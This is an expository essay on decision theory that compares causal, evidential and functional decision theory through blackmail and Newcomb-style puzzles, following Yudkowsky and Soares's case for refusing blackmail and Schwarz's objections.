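# Refusing Blackmail After the Threat Has Been Made: An Objection to Functional Decision Theory

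## Blackmail, prediction and three theories of rational choice

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when you are unsure of the outcome. For most everyday choices, it hardly matters which of the main theories you follow, but it matters a great deal when someone has predicted your choice and already acted on the prediction. Blackmail is often like this, because a sensible blackmailer picks people they expect to pay. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes functional decision theory (FDT) as a replacement for the two standard theories of rational choice. One of FDT's most disputed consequences is that you should sometimes refuse a blackmailer even after the threat has arrived, when refusing will leave you far worse off than paying.

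Suppose a woman opens a letter from a blackmailer who has copies of messages that would get her fired, a loss she would put at $200,000. He wants $1,000 to keep quiet and will publish the messages if she doesn't pay. Publishing would also cost him about $50,000, because the police could then trace him, so he chooses his targets carefully. He studies people first and writes to everyone who would pay. He also writes by mistake to one in every thousand who would refuse.

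This woman is the one in a thousand who gets a blackmail letter even though she has never been the sort to give in to threats. Nobody will ever learn how she responded, and she will never meet another blackmailer, so refusing would not gain her a reputation. Paying would cost her $1,000. If she follows FDT, she refuses and loses $200,000, and the blackmailer also ends up worse off. Critics of FDT think this is plainly the wrong choice. Its defenders answer that people like her rarely get such letters.

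### The order of moves

Blackmail problems of this kind run in a fixed order:

1. The blackmailer predicts what the target (the person or system from whom he would demand payment) would do in the face of a threat.
2. He makes the threat or leaves her alone.
3. If he has made it, she pays the demand, *r*, or refuses.
4. If she refuses, he carries out the threat. She loses *L*, which is larger than *r*, and he loses something too.

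In the story, *r* is $1,000 and *L* is $200,000. A payer is a target who would give in at step 3, and a refuser is one who would not.

The prediction at step 1 is about a situation that may never occur. If the blackmailer foresees a refusal, he makes no threat, so the refusal never happens. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a 2026 blog post, uses the term "counterfactual predictor" for someone like this, who knows what you would have done in a scenario that may not be the real one.

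The blackmailer predicts whether the target will pay because a failed threat is expensive. *Credible Commitments*, a set of university lecture notes, points out that a threat costs its maker when it fails, whereas a promise does so when it works. Let *c* be what a refusal costs the blackmailer and *q* the chance that the target pays. On average the threat brings him *qr* and costs him (1 − *q*)*c*, so it is worth making only if *q* is greater than *c*/(*r* + *c*). If *r* is $1,000 and *c* is $50,000, *q* must be above about 98%. If a refusal cost him only $100, a one-in-ten chance of payment would be enough.

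So it matters which kind of blackmailer the target faces. A selective blackmailer threatens only people he expects to pay. An indiscriminate one makes threats whatever he expects, perhaps because he loses almost nothing if they fail, so he threatens refusers as often as payers. The woman is a refuser who got her letter because a selective blackmailer wrongly predicted that she would pay. If he never made mistakes, no refuser would get such a letter, so the puzzle needs a blackmailer who is very good at predicting but not perfect.

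In step 4, the blackmailer might seem to be bluffing, since once the woman has refused, he gains nothing by publishing and loses $50,000. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, held that threats are generally implausible for this reason, and one of his remedies was for the threatener to bind himself irrevocably. Decision theorists usually build this commitment into the case. In an early version from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015), a researcher blackmails an artificial agent that trades stocks, which he can predict perfectly from its source code. He has a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once he releases it, it lies dormant for a day, and only a payment of $100 million can stop it. He is very averse to risk and releases it only when quite sure he will be paid. Yudkowsky and Soares's later version,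 in which a program publishes a secret, also commits the blackmailer to the threat. The threat is therefore not a bluff, and the target must choose between losing *r* and losing *L*.

### Three ways to weigh the letter

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal consequences are best in expectation, meaning on an average weighted by probability. The woman cannot change the fact that the letter was sent, so under CDT she compares losing $1,000 with losing $200,000 and pays.

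Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Given that the letter has come, news that she had paid would mean a $1,000 loss and news that she had refused would mean a $200,000 loss, so under EDT she pays too.

EDT and CDT agree about the letter, but they differ in how acts are compared. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that under both theories you choose the act with the best spread of outcomes, but under CDT you hold fixed everything outside your control when you compare acts. Sjölander (2026) gives the formal version in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. An EDT agent picks the act *a* that maximizes E(*U* | *A* = *a*), her expected utility given that she does *a*. A CDT agent maximizes E(*U*(*a*)), her expected utility if an outside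 intervention set her act to *a*. Imagine a gene that makes people fond of smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers would then do worse on average, so E(*U* | *A* = *a*) is lower for smoking than for not smoking. But making someone smoke would do them no harm, so E(*U*(*a*)) is no lower for smoking.

FDT is the view that one should choose the best output for one's decision procedure, counting every place where that procedure runs or where someone predicts it. The woman therefore compares what would happen if her procedure's output were "pay" with what would happen if it were "refuse". If it is "pay", the blackmailer foresees this and writes, and she loses $1,000. If it is "refuse", he writes only one time in a thousand, so her expected loss is a thousandth of $200,000, or $200. Under FDT she therefore refuses. This answer depends on the blackmailer's error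 rate, and paying could be better if he were less accurate. She pays an indiscriminate blackmailer, just as under CDT, because the letter would have come whatever her procedure was.

Yudkowsky and Soares write FDT's rule as choosing the action *a* that maximizes E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)), where *V* is utility, *P* is the agent's beliefs, *G* is her map of what depends on what, and *x* is what she has observed. The "do" marks an intervention, which sets one thing by hand and lets whatever depends on it change accordingly. A CDT agent intervenes on her own physical act, whereas an FDT agent intervenes on the output of her decision procedure, so the blackmailer's prediction changes too.

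A CDT agent uses the letter to rule out every scenario in which no letter came. An FDT agent uses it only to identify which output she is choosing, the one for the case where a letter has come. She still counts scenarios in which that output would have kept the blackmailer from writing. The dispute is about this last step. Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that she can no longer choose a life without the blackmail.

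### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares need a link between the choice and the prediction to justify varying them together. The choice can't cause the prediction, because the prediction came earlier. They instead appeal to what they call subjunctive dependence, which holds between two things that match because both compute, or model, the same decision procedure.

Their illustration is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each working out 6288 + 1048. If you see one display 7336, you can be fairly sure the other does too. Neither sends the other a signal, and they may differ completely in design, but they match because they are doing the same sum. The possibility that a cosmic ray has struck one of the circuits weakens the inference without destroying it. In the blackmail story, the woman's deliberation corresponds to one calculator and the blackmailer's model of her to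 the other, while his error rate of one in a thousand corresponds to the chance of a cosmic ray strike.

Not every correlation is a subjunctive dependence. If the calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would have left the Tokyo one pink. The correlation between the smoking gene and smoking is similar, because the gene does not compute the smoker's decision. FDT agents ignore such correlations, so they smoke, as CDT agents do. Causal dependence, however, is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down the Paris calculator's display would have written something else if the display had been different.

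The idea of subjunctive dependence has a weakness. Logic determines what a procedure outputs for a given input, so imagining a different output means imagining something impossible, like 6288 + 1048 equalling 3159. People do seem able to reason about such suppositions, but nobody has a general method for working out from observation which things depend subjunctively on which. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) bases the theory on the same idea, with separate implementations of one function agreeing for logical rather than causal reasons.

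### Boxes you can see into

The blackmail case most closely resembles a variant of Newcomb's problem, the standard puzzle about choosing after someone has predicted your choice. In the original, an agent faces two boxes, one holding a visible $1,000 and the other opaque. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, EDT favors taking only the opaque box, because the expected payoff is $990,000, against $11,000 for taking both. A CDT agent takes both, because doing so yields an extra $1,000 whatever the opaque box already holds. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts 57 years of debate without a consensus.

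In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. When the agent sees that both are full, CDT still recommends taking both, and now EDT does too, because the agent can see that taking both will get her $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. An FDT agent leaves the $1,000. If her decision procedure led her to take both boxes when she saw them full, the predictor would very likely have foreseen this and left the large box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that a policy of taking both is worth about $11,000 on average, and a policy of leaving the $1,000 about $990,000.

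In both the blackmail and transparent-box problems, the agent sees the result of the prediction before she chooses, and FDT requires her to give up a sure gain because of how the prediction would have gone otherwise. But blackmail is a harsher test of FDT. An agent who leaves the $1,000 and sees a full box was predicted correctly, so she gets a million dollars and passes up only a small extra. A refuser who receives a blackmail letter was predicted incorrectly, and she has already missed out on everything she stood to gain from being a refuser.

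### Policies, acts and precommitment

A policy is a rule fixed for all the situations one might meet, such as "if a blackmailer threatens me, I refuse". An act is a single choice in the situation one is in, such as refusing this letter today. The woman's $200 is the figure for her policy, an average that includes all the times the blackmailer would have left her alone, while the $200,000 is for her act.

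Yudkowsky and Soares's 2017 version of FDT is formally a rule for choosing acts, but it also considers scenarios in which the blackmail letter never arrived. In footnotes, they say they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a policy that specifies what she would do for each thing she might observe. They say they left that version out because the two differ only in some problems with several agents. Soares and Fallenstein had earlier treated policy selection as a separate insight from how to reason about a procedure's output.

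Someone who thinks it is irrational to refuse blackmail can still approve of being the kind of person who refuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a similar position on Newcomb's problem, where a causal decision theorist may grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box but maintain that taking one box is irrational.

A precommitment is a step taken in advance that makes a later choice certain. Announcing that you will refuse does not qualify. As Schelling wrote about threats of war in *The Art of Commitment*, "Saying so, unfortunately, does not make it true." Suppose that a year ago the woman had signed an enforceable contract to forfeit $300,000 if she ever paid a blackmailer. Paying would now cost her $301,000 and refusing $200,000, so she would refuse under CDT and EDT as well. If the blackmailer could have found out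 about the contract before making his prediction, it would also have prevented the letter through ordinary causation. A contract signed after he posted the letter would be too late to prevent it.

A CDT agent who foresaw the blackmail would gladly sign a contract binding her to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize that CDT and EDT agents would both pay for the chance to bind themselves this way, whereas an FDT agent needs no contract, because when the threat comes she decides as she would have bound herself to decide. The woman in the story has signed nothing, so she is free to pay the $1,000, and whether she does depends on how she makes decisions.

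## The program that publishes a secret: Yudkowsky and Soares's case for refusing

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for refusal with a problem they call Mechanical Blackmail, which they adapted from the story of the stock-trading agent and the virus. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both him and his target. He has written a program that will publish it on the internet, doing $1,000,000 of damage to each of them. Once he starts the program, only the target can stop it, by wiring him $1,000 within 24 hours. He predicts her perfectly, and he starts the program if and only if he foresees that she would pay. When it starts, it automatically sends her a blackmail letter.

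The blackmailer stands to gain $1,000 or lose $1,000,000, and so needs to be more than about 99.9% sure of payment for the threat to be worth making. The demand is also tiny next to the target's loss. A target who refuses in Mechanical Blackmail loses 1,000 times as much as one who pays, compared with 1.5 times as much in Soares and Fallenstein's case, where a researcher demanded $100 million to avert a loss of $150 million.

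Yudkowsky and Soares give the letter to three characters. Carl follows CDT, Eve follows EDT and Fiona follows FDT.

Carl takes it as settled that the program is running. For him, E(*V* | do(Act = pay), Obs = letter) is −$1,000, where "Obs" stands for what he has observed. Replacing "pay" with "refuse" gives −$1,000,000, so he pays. He may well regret the situation, like the CDT agent Soares and Fallenstein imagine, who wishes that nobody had released the virus but pays anyway because refusing would be worse.

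Eve also pays, though the perfect predictor complicates her reasoning. If the blackmailer never errs, the letter proves that she will pay, so refusing has probability zero. On the usual definition, an expectation conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for EDT leaves such acts out, so Eve pays because she has no other act to compare. Schwarz points out that many philosophers reject this treatment of zero-probability events. This matters little here, because if the blackmailer has even the slightest chance of error, Eve can compare −$1,000 with −$1,000,000, and she pays.

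The blackmailer can follow this reasoning as well as anyone, so he starts the program for both Carl and Eve.

### Fiona's two hypotheticals

Fiona's map of the problem contains two outputs of her decision procedure: FDT(letter), for the case where a letter has come, and FDT(no letter), for the case where none has. The blackmailer wants to know what she would do if threatened, so he bases his decision on FDT(letter). If he starts the program, she acts on FDT(letter); otherwise she acts on FDT(no letter) and has nothing to pay.

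When the letter arrives, she reasons as follows:

1. She uses the letter only to pick out the variable she will set, which is FDT(letter).
2. She sets FDT(letter) to "pay" and works out what follows. The blackmailer almost certainly foresees payment and starts the program. She pays and loses $1,000.
3. She sets FDT(letter) to "refuse" and works out what follows. If the program ran, she would almost certainly lose $1,000,000. But the blackmailer foresees the refusal, so the chance that he runs it is close to zero, and she loses nothing.
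4. She prefers losing nothing to losing $1,000, so she refuses.

Step 3 is the strange one, because Fiona judges refusing by a scenario in which she never refuses anybody. In that scenario, no letter comes, and FDT(letter) is computed only in the blackmailer's model of her. Yudkowsky and Soares openly accept this. They hold that Fiona should imagine a world in which the blackmailer probably left her alone, even while she is holding his letter.

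Schwarz objects that this can't answer the question "what would happen if she refused?" Trivially, if she were to refuse, she would refuse, so a scenario in which she doesn't refuse can't be what would happen if she did. He concludes that FDT is not just CDT with an unusual view of what depends on what, although parts of the 2017 paper read that way. He thinks FDT's defenders should say plainly that Fiona instead supposes that the theory's output for this problem is "refuse".

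That repair makes the theory clearer but may remove the support that Yudkowsky and Soares claim from a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce. The theorem shows that an agent whose preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions can be described as maximizing expected utility. Schwarz doubts that it carries over to FDT. One of its conditions is that when we suppose an act, the agent performs that act within the supposition. But if we suppose in the blackmail case that FDT's output is "refuse", the agent probably has no occasion to refuse.

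Another problem is that FDT requires supposing a mathematical falsehood. Mathematicians do this in proofs by contradiction, as when they suppose that there is a largest prime and derive an absurdity. But they accept whatever follows from the supposition, and everything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT(letter) had an output it doesn't have, the blackmailer would write and he also wouldn't. Schwarz also asks whether supposing a different output for one problem leaves FDT's outputs for other problems unchanged. That question hardly matters in Mechanical Blackmail, because Fiona has no decision to make if no letter comes.

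These are serious gaps in the theory, but the verdict on the letter doesn't depend on filling them. Schwarz suggests supposing instead "I am the kind of agent who chooses this", which involves no impossibility. If Fiona compared her options that way, she would still refuse, because agents who refuse rarely receive such letters.

Fiona's calculation depends on how the blackmailer makes his predictions. Neal suggests that FDT applies most clearly when the predictor has an extremely accurate model of the agent's decision function, and less clearly when the predictor sorts people into categories. Suppose a blackmailer writes to divorced dentists because divorced dentists have paid him before. He isn't modeling Fiona's decision procedure, so it is doubtful that a different output would have kept him away. Neal allows for the opposite answer, in which Fiona imagines the earlier targets choosing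 differently along with her. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the question by giving their blackmailer perfect foresight about Fiona herself.

### Why she doesn't start from the letter

Soares defends Fiona's reasoning in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange with an anonymous correspondent published by his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His argument addresses the natural worry that she is ignoring evidence, since she already has the letter. To make a prediction, he explains, a predictor has to picture the agent in a situation that may never arise. If the pictured agent would act in a way that contradicts the situation, the predictor learns that it can't arise. In Soares's words, "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked, which is sufficient." In Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer pictures Fiona with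 the letter and sees her refuse. He writes only to people who would pay, so he doesn't write to her.

Soares and Fallenstein make the similar point that an agent that refuses to condition on the virus acts as if it didn't know whether it was really seeing the virus or was only part of the blackmailer's prediction.

This defense is hard to fault if the predictor is perfect. But it doesn't apply to the refuser who gets a letter by mistake, who is the person critics care about. Her refusal involves no contradiction, and the program will publish her secret. To justify her refusal, Yudkowsky and Soares need an argument about how refusers fare on average.

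### Nine letters in ten thousand

They supply one by supposing that the blackmailer has a 0.0009 probability of wrongly predicting that a refuser will pay. Fiona again compares two hypotheticals. If she is a payer, he always writes and she always loses $1,000. If she is a refuser, he writes only when he errs, and she then loses $1,000,000, for an expected loss of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900. So she refuses, which saves her $100 on average.

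If 10,000 people like Fiona each have a blackmailer of this kind and all are payers, they lose $10 million in total. If all are refusers, nine of them get letters and lose $9 million in total. Refusing saves the group $1 million, but nine people bear the whole loss, and each could have avoided it by paying $1,000 once the letter came.

Even a small chance that the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer can make paying cheaper than refusing. If that chance is *e*, refusing costs *e* × $1,000,000 on average and paying costs $1,000. The two costs are equal when *e* is 0.1%, the demand divided by the threatened loss. Fiona refuses below that rate and pays above it.

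| Chance of a mistaken threat | Expected loss from refusing | Loss from paying | What Fiona does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | $110 | $1,000 | Refuses |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | Refuses |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | Either |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | Pays |

Yudkowsky and Soares write that Fiona pays if the chance of error is 0.011%. But by their own arithmetic, refusing would then cost her only $110 on average, so she should refuse. They almost certainly meant 0.11%, which is as far above the cut-off as their other figure, 0.09%, is below it. The slip doesn't affect their argument, but a reader who trusts the printed figure will conclude that Fiona gives in to a blackmailer who is better at spotting refusers, which is the opposite of what the theory implies.

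With the correct figures, Fiona accepts a million-dollar loss if the error rate is 0.09% but wires $1,000 if it is 0.11%. Carl and Eve don't use the rate once they have the letter. In Soares and Fallenstein's virus case, where the demand is two-thirds of the loss, the same arithmetic would favor refusing until the researcher mistook two out of three refusers for payers. The small demand in Mechanical Blackmail makes refusing look outrageous, but it also means that a follower of FDT refuses only if the blackmailer is extremely accurate.

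Yudkowsky and Soares say that Fiona refuses even though she knows the blackmailer has predicted wrongly, because it is advantageous to be "the kind of agent that makes such decisions". They think she should refuse even if it brings her low utility in the world she actually observes. They call such conclusions odd, and they allow that enough oddity might be evidence against FDT, by suggesting that it would do badly in some fair test nobody has yet thought of.

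Yudkowsky and Soares don't accept that Fiona is deluded about what she can control. In a deterministic world an agent can do only one thing, so on their view a CDT agent who weighs two acts is also imagining something that can't happen. If Fiona can't control the output of her procedure, then Carl can't control his act either. Schwarz rejects the comparison. He argues that standard versions of CDT don't require supposing anything impossible, because to consider taking one box in Newcomb's problem is to consider a scenario in which your decision function has that output too. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, they have shown only that Fiona's way of imagining alternatives is no more confused than Carl's. It could still be the wrong one to use after the letter has arrived.

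### A letter about termites

XOR Blackmail, another puzzle from the same papers, is a different problem, though it can look like further support for refusing. A homeowner hears a rumor of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and writes to her if and only if exactly one of two things holds: there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on getting the letter, or there are termites and she won't pay. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or".) The predictor is reporting a fact about her house, not threatening her. Carl refuses because paying would not get rid of any termites. Eve pays because, once the letter has come, her paying would be evidence that the house is sound. Fiona refuses because, as Soares explains in the MIRI exchange, her output affects only when the letter comes. A payer gets it when the house is sound, and a refuser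 gets it when the house is infested. In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, an agent with a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million in a scandal gets a similar letter asking for $100 million. An agent that would pay can expect to lose about $100.2 million, and one that would refuse about $0.6 million. The homeowner loses nothing by refusing, since the termites were there anyway, whereas Fiona's refusal in Mechanical Blackmail lets the program publish.

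### Binding yourself and rewriting yourself

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that Carl would pay in advance for a contract that forced him to refuse. He would pay up to $1,000 for it against a perfect predictor, and up to $100 against one who errs 0.09% of the time. They argue that if it is rational to precommit to something, it must also be rational to behave, predictably, as though you had.

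Carl can resist that step. He wants the contract because signing it would prevent the letter, and once he has the letter, that reason is gone. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and Joyce, accept the result and hold that it can be rational to choose one way beforehand and another later. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather keep the word "rational" for a procedure that its own followers would not want to replace.

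Soares and Fallenstein strengthen the argument with a case in which even the chance to precommit doesn't help Carl. In Retro Blackmail, the researcher obtains the trading agent's original source code, and the agent then gets a chance to rewrite itself. The researcher decides whether to release the virus only after that, based on what the original code would lead the agent to do. It seems sensible for the agent to rewrite itself so that it can't pay. The researcher could predict this from the original code and so wouldn't release the virus.

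A CDT agent doesn't rewrite itself, because the researcher is studying a copy and nothing the agent does now can affect what the copy does. If the copy would bind itself to refuse, no virus is coming and the agent gains nothing by binding itself. If the copy would not, the virus is coming, and an agent bound to refuse will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. The copy reasons the same way and stays unbound, so the researcher collects his $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent sure that its copy would stay unbound would pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

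This case also separates two ideas in the argument for refusing. The first is to amend CDT so that the agent picks the best policy before taking account of what it observes, which decision theorists call being updateless. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a discussion between MIRI researchers and staff of the funder Open Philanthropy, describes a 2009 theory of this type, by Wei Dai, as choosing whatever you would have precommitted to without the benefit of any observations. According to Soares and Fallenstein, an updateless version of CDT would make an agent refuse in the ordinary virus case. But that agent still pays in Retro Blackmail, because it treats the copy's choice as independent of its own. To refuse there, it must also treat both choices as outputs of the same procedure.

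Soares concedes that none of this could persuade a true CDT agent, because CDT is internally consistent. He thinks Retro Blackmail can persuade people because they are not CDT agents by nature and can judge the theory by how bad its results look. But the same test counts against FDT when a refuser opens a mistaken letter, since losing $1,000,000 to save $1,000 looks bad too.

In their last argument, Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether Fiona would rewrite herself after the letter came, if she could. She might become a CDT agent, pay the $1,000 and then turn back. They answer that she wouldn't want to. If FDT led its followers to do this, the blackmailer would foresee it and write to them more often. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, FDT is "reflectively stable" in fair problems, meaning that its followers never see a reason to switch to another theory.

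Carl, by contrast, would pay to stop being a CDT agent if he had enough warning. This gives anyone who thinks a theory of rational choice shouldn't lead its followers to abandon it a reason to prefer FDT. Once the letter has arrived, though, Carl is as stable as Fiona, since he wants to pay and his theory allows it. And Fiona decides whether to keep her procedure by considering the same hypotheticals that led her to refuse, including the one in which no letter came. Someone who thinks she shouldn't consider that hypothetical won't be persuaded when she uses it to endorse her own procedure.

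## Donald, Stormy and the one-dollar demand: Schwarz's counterexample

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and recommended major revisions. The editors rejected it because it had already been revised once and still had serious problems. In 2018 Schwarz posted some of his complaints about the paper on his blog, along with his reasons for thinking that FDT is wrong. He separated the complaints from his disagreement with the theory because he rarely finds the arguments in published papers convincing. His first counterexample to FDT involves blackmail.

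Donald has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy has found out. If she demands hush money, he can pay her or expose her as a blackmailer. Exposing her would hurt him more than paying, because it would also make his indiscretion public. Stormy knows this, so it is in her interest to blackmail him. If she knew that he would expose her anyway, she would leave him alone. Donald does the damage himself by refusing, whereas a program does it in Mechanical Blackmail, so it doesn't matter here whether Stormy would have carried out a threat.

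Schwarz presents this as a standard example of a situation in which it would be better to be irrational. Decision theorists have long accepted that such situations exist, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that the supposedly irrational choice is rational. One commenter suggested that Donald only needs to seem irrational. Schwarz agreed that this would help him, but thought there was also a sense in which he would be better off if he really were irrational and always had been. Pretending is less useful the better Stormy is at reading people.

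### Ruin for the sake of a dollar

Schwarz then lowers the demand to $1. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a single payment to the blackmailer would keep it secret. "Of course you should pay!" he writes. Under FDT you should refuse, because the kind of person who refuses would probably not have received the threat. Schwarz can't see how that is relevant to someone who has received it, and he calls the recommendation insane.

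Schwarz adds that the blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting how you will react, but not infallible, so a follower of FDT could still face the demand. He also stipulates that you are rationally certain you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't serve as a signal to future blackmailers. Otherwise, even a CDT agent might refuse in order to deter them, and the case would no longer distinguish the two theories.

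The word "extremely" in the first clarification matters. In October 2022 a commenter named James objected that FDT would have you pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand was small enough. Yudkowsky and Soares's own arithmetic supports his objection. Suppose the woman whose messages could cost her $200,000 is asked for $1 instead of $1,000. If the blackmailer still mistakes one refuser in a thousand for a payer, refusing costs her $200 on average, so FDT has her pay. She refuses only if he mistakes fewer than one refuser in 200,000 for a payer.

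Schwarz granted that FDT may recommend paying, depending on how fallible the blackmailer is. But he needs only one possible blackmailer who is reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing. In the clarification James quoted, the blackmailer was merely not infallible, so Schwarz seems to have added "extremely reliable" afterward.

With that wording, the case works as Schwarz intends. Suppose the blackmailer mistakenly threatens one refuser in a million. A million payers would lose $1 million in total, while a million refusers would lose $200,000. The refusers do better as a group, but their whole loss falls on one woman, who could have avoided it by paying $1.

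### The premise that FDT rejects

Schwarz doesn't set out his objection in numbered steps, but it comes to this:

1. The blackmailer has made his threat, and nothing the target does now can change that.
2. In deciding what to do, she should compare only the outcomes that are still open to her.
3. Two outcomes are still open: she pays and loses $1, or she refuses and faces ruin.
4. Losing $1 is far better than ruin.
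5. So she should pay.

FDT's defenders can accept every premise except the second. They don't think refusing changes the past. Yudkowsky and Soares say of Fiona in Newcomb's problem that, if she understands modern physics, she knows that information can't travel backward in time. The clarification about future blackmailers secures premise 3, and nobody disputes premise 4. But premise 2 rules out the comparison that leads Fiona to refuse, because one of her two hypotheticals is a life without the letter, which Schwarz says "isn't on the table."

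A commenter called dxu picks out the same premise in *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, a discussion of the post on the forum LessWrong, where FDT has many supporters. dxu says Schwarz assumes that how you got into a situation is irrelevant, because it doesn't change the fact that you are in it. dxu calls the assumption extremely persuasive but false, and suggests that Schwarz didn't realize he was making it.

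To show what is wrong with it, dxu imagines a superintelligence that predicts whether you would beat Kasparov at chess, and gives you $500 if it predicts that you would. The game never takes place, yet the money depends on how it would have gone. In the same way, whether a blackmailer threatens you can depend on what you would do if he did.

Carl, the CDT agent, could agree with all of that. As dxu concedes, the chess example isn't strictly a decision problem, because the person who gets the money never has a choice to make. Premise 2 is about someone who does have a choice, after the prediction has had its effect. dxu tries to connect the two cases by suggesting that whoever is holding the letter may exist only in the blackmailer's prediction. Schwarz replied in 2020 that he was sure he was the real version of himself. He acknowledged this assumption, but found it plausible and had seen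 no convincing argument against it in the paper or in dxu's comment.

The anonymous correspondent in the exchange MIRI published took a similar view. The correspondent wrote that FDT is the best algorithm to have beforehand, but that someone who cares about her own life from now on should do whatever is best for her given what she knows. Soares answered that anyone who can commit to future behavior should commit now to acting on FDT in every problem that begins in her future. That may be good advice before a letter comes, but it gives a woman who already has a letter and made no such commitment no reason to reject premise 2.

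### Can a refuser ever face the demand?

Many supporters of FDT reply that Schwarz's case can't arise. Heighn argued on LessWrong that an FDT agent never faces Stormy's demand, because she would know the agent wouldn't pay. A commenter on Schwarz's blog spelled out the argument in January 2019. If a blackmailer who is guaranteed to predict correctly has threatened you, you are certain not to refuse. Nobody receives the demand and refuses it, so there is no loss to count against FDT.

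Soares gives this reply some support in the MIRI exchange, where he argues that the point of a decision theory is to rule out bad outcomes. He imagines an agent choosing between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she will then need a $1,000 hospital visit. She also "knows" that she takes the $100 if and only if a ray has hit her. An EDT agent reasons that taking the $100 would mean a net loss of $900, so she takes the $1, and what she "knew" remains true. A CDT or FDT agent takes the $100, which shows that it was false. Whether the problem is consistent therefore depends on the agent who faces it. Similarly, the story of a perfect blackmailer is inconsistent if the person being blackmailed is a refuser.

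But this works only if the blackmailer is perfect, and Schwarz's isn't. Soares writes that a decision theory should make bad futures "impossible (or at least very unlikely)". The qualification matters because someone can still end up in a very unlikely future.

Schwarz gave essentially this answer to the comment on his blog. He had meant all his cases to involve fallible predictors, so a CDT agent can do better than an FDT agent in them. He told Heighn the same thing. Heighn then accepted that the verdict depends on Stormy's accuracy, and calculated, using payoffs he chose for the purpose, that Donald should refuse if she is right more than 90% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares also can't say that the case never arises, since they have Fiona refuse a blackmailer who she knows has predicted wrongly.

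In *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, one commenter tried to restore the contradiction by arguing that if we stipulate that someone follows FDT, we also stipulate that people know he exposes blackmailers, so it makes no sense to suppose that anyone blackmails him. Another commenter replied that people do stupid things all the time. That seems right. Donald's reputation would make blackmailing him a bad idea, but someone could still do it. A defender of the original reply then explained that it was about a formalized problem in which the blackmailer's decision depends entirely on what the victim would do. The reply is correct for that problem, but Schwarz posed a different one.

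The comment from January 2019 also made a fallback argument that even if the blackmailer can err, FDT still comes out ahead, because the situations in which CDT does better are less likely than those in which FDT does better. This argument accepts that the $1 case can happen and disputes only how much it should count. Schwarz agreed that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he didn't think this was an adequate test of a decision theory. He preferred to take many different decision problems as given, ignore how an agent came to face each one, and ask which theory does better in them, though he admitted he couldn't prove that this test was better.

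Even against a perfect blackmailer, FDT's defenders have to say what a refuser should do if she receives the demand, since he leaves her alone only because he has worked out that she would refuse. Ben Levinstein, who wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus* with Soares, compares this to backward induction in game theory, which supposes that the players have reached a final decision that rational players would never reach. So it is fair to ask which choice would be right after a demand, even if nobody ever has to make it.

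### Judging a refusal by cases without one

Schwarz's technical complaint is that an agent following FDT evaluates refusing by considering scenarios in which the agent doesn't refuse. On a popular version of CDT, you evaluate an act by what would happen if you did it. If FDT used this method, Schwarz writes, it would be a special case of CDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares would need to defend some surprising claims about ordinary conditional sentences.

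He illustrates this with the transparent boxes. The large box in front of you is empty. By the normal rules of English, if you took only that box, you would get an empty box. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to say that you would get a million dollars. The fact that people who take one box tend to get rich doesn't settle what "if you took only that box, you would get a million dollars" means. Schwarz allows another reading, which he credits to the philosopher Terry Horgan. If the predictor is highly reliable, you can imagine a different choice by first imagining a different prediction, and then it may be true that you would have got the million.

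That second reading doesn't help with blackmail, because if the blackmailer hadn't written, Fiona would have had nothing to refuse.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a partial answer, because they don't treat Fiona's hypotheticals as descriptions of possible worlds. They compare them to notes on scratch paper, which she uses to rank her options and then throws away. If the hypotheticals lead to good choices, it may not matter that no English conditional matches them. But this answer doesn't support their claim that Joyce's representation theorem applies to FDT.

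The theorem covers the agent's beliefs under a supposition, such as how likely she thinks each outcome is, supposing she refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Joyce left open which kind of supposition an agent should use. CDT and EDT use different kinds, and Yudkowsky and Soares see FDT as using a third.

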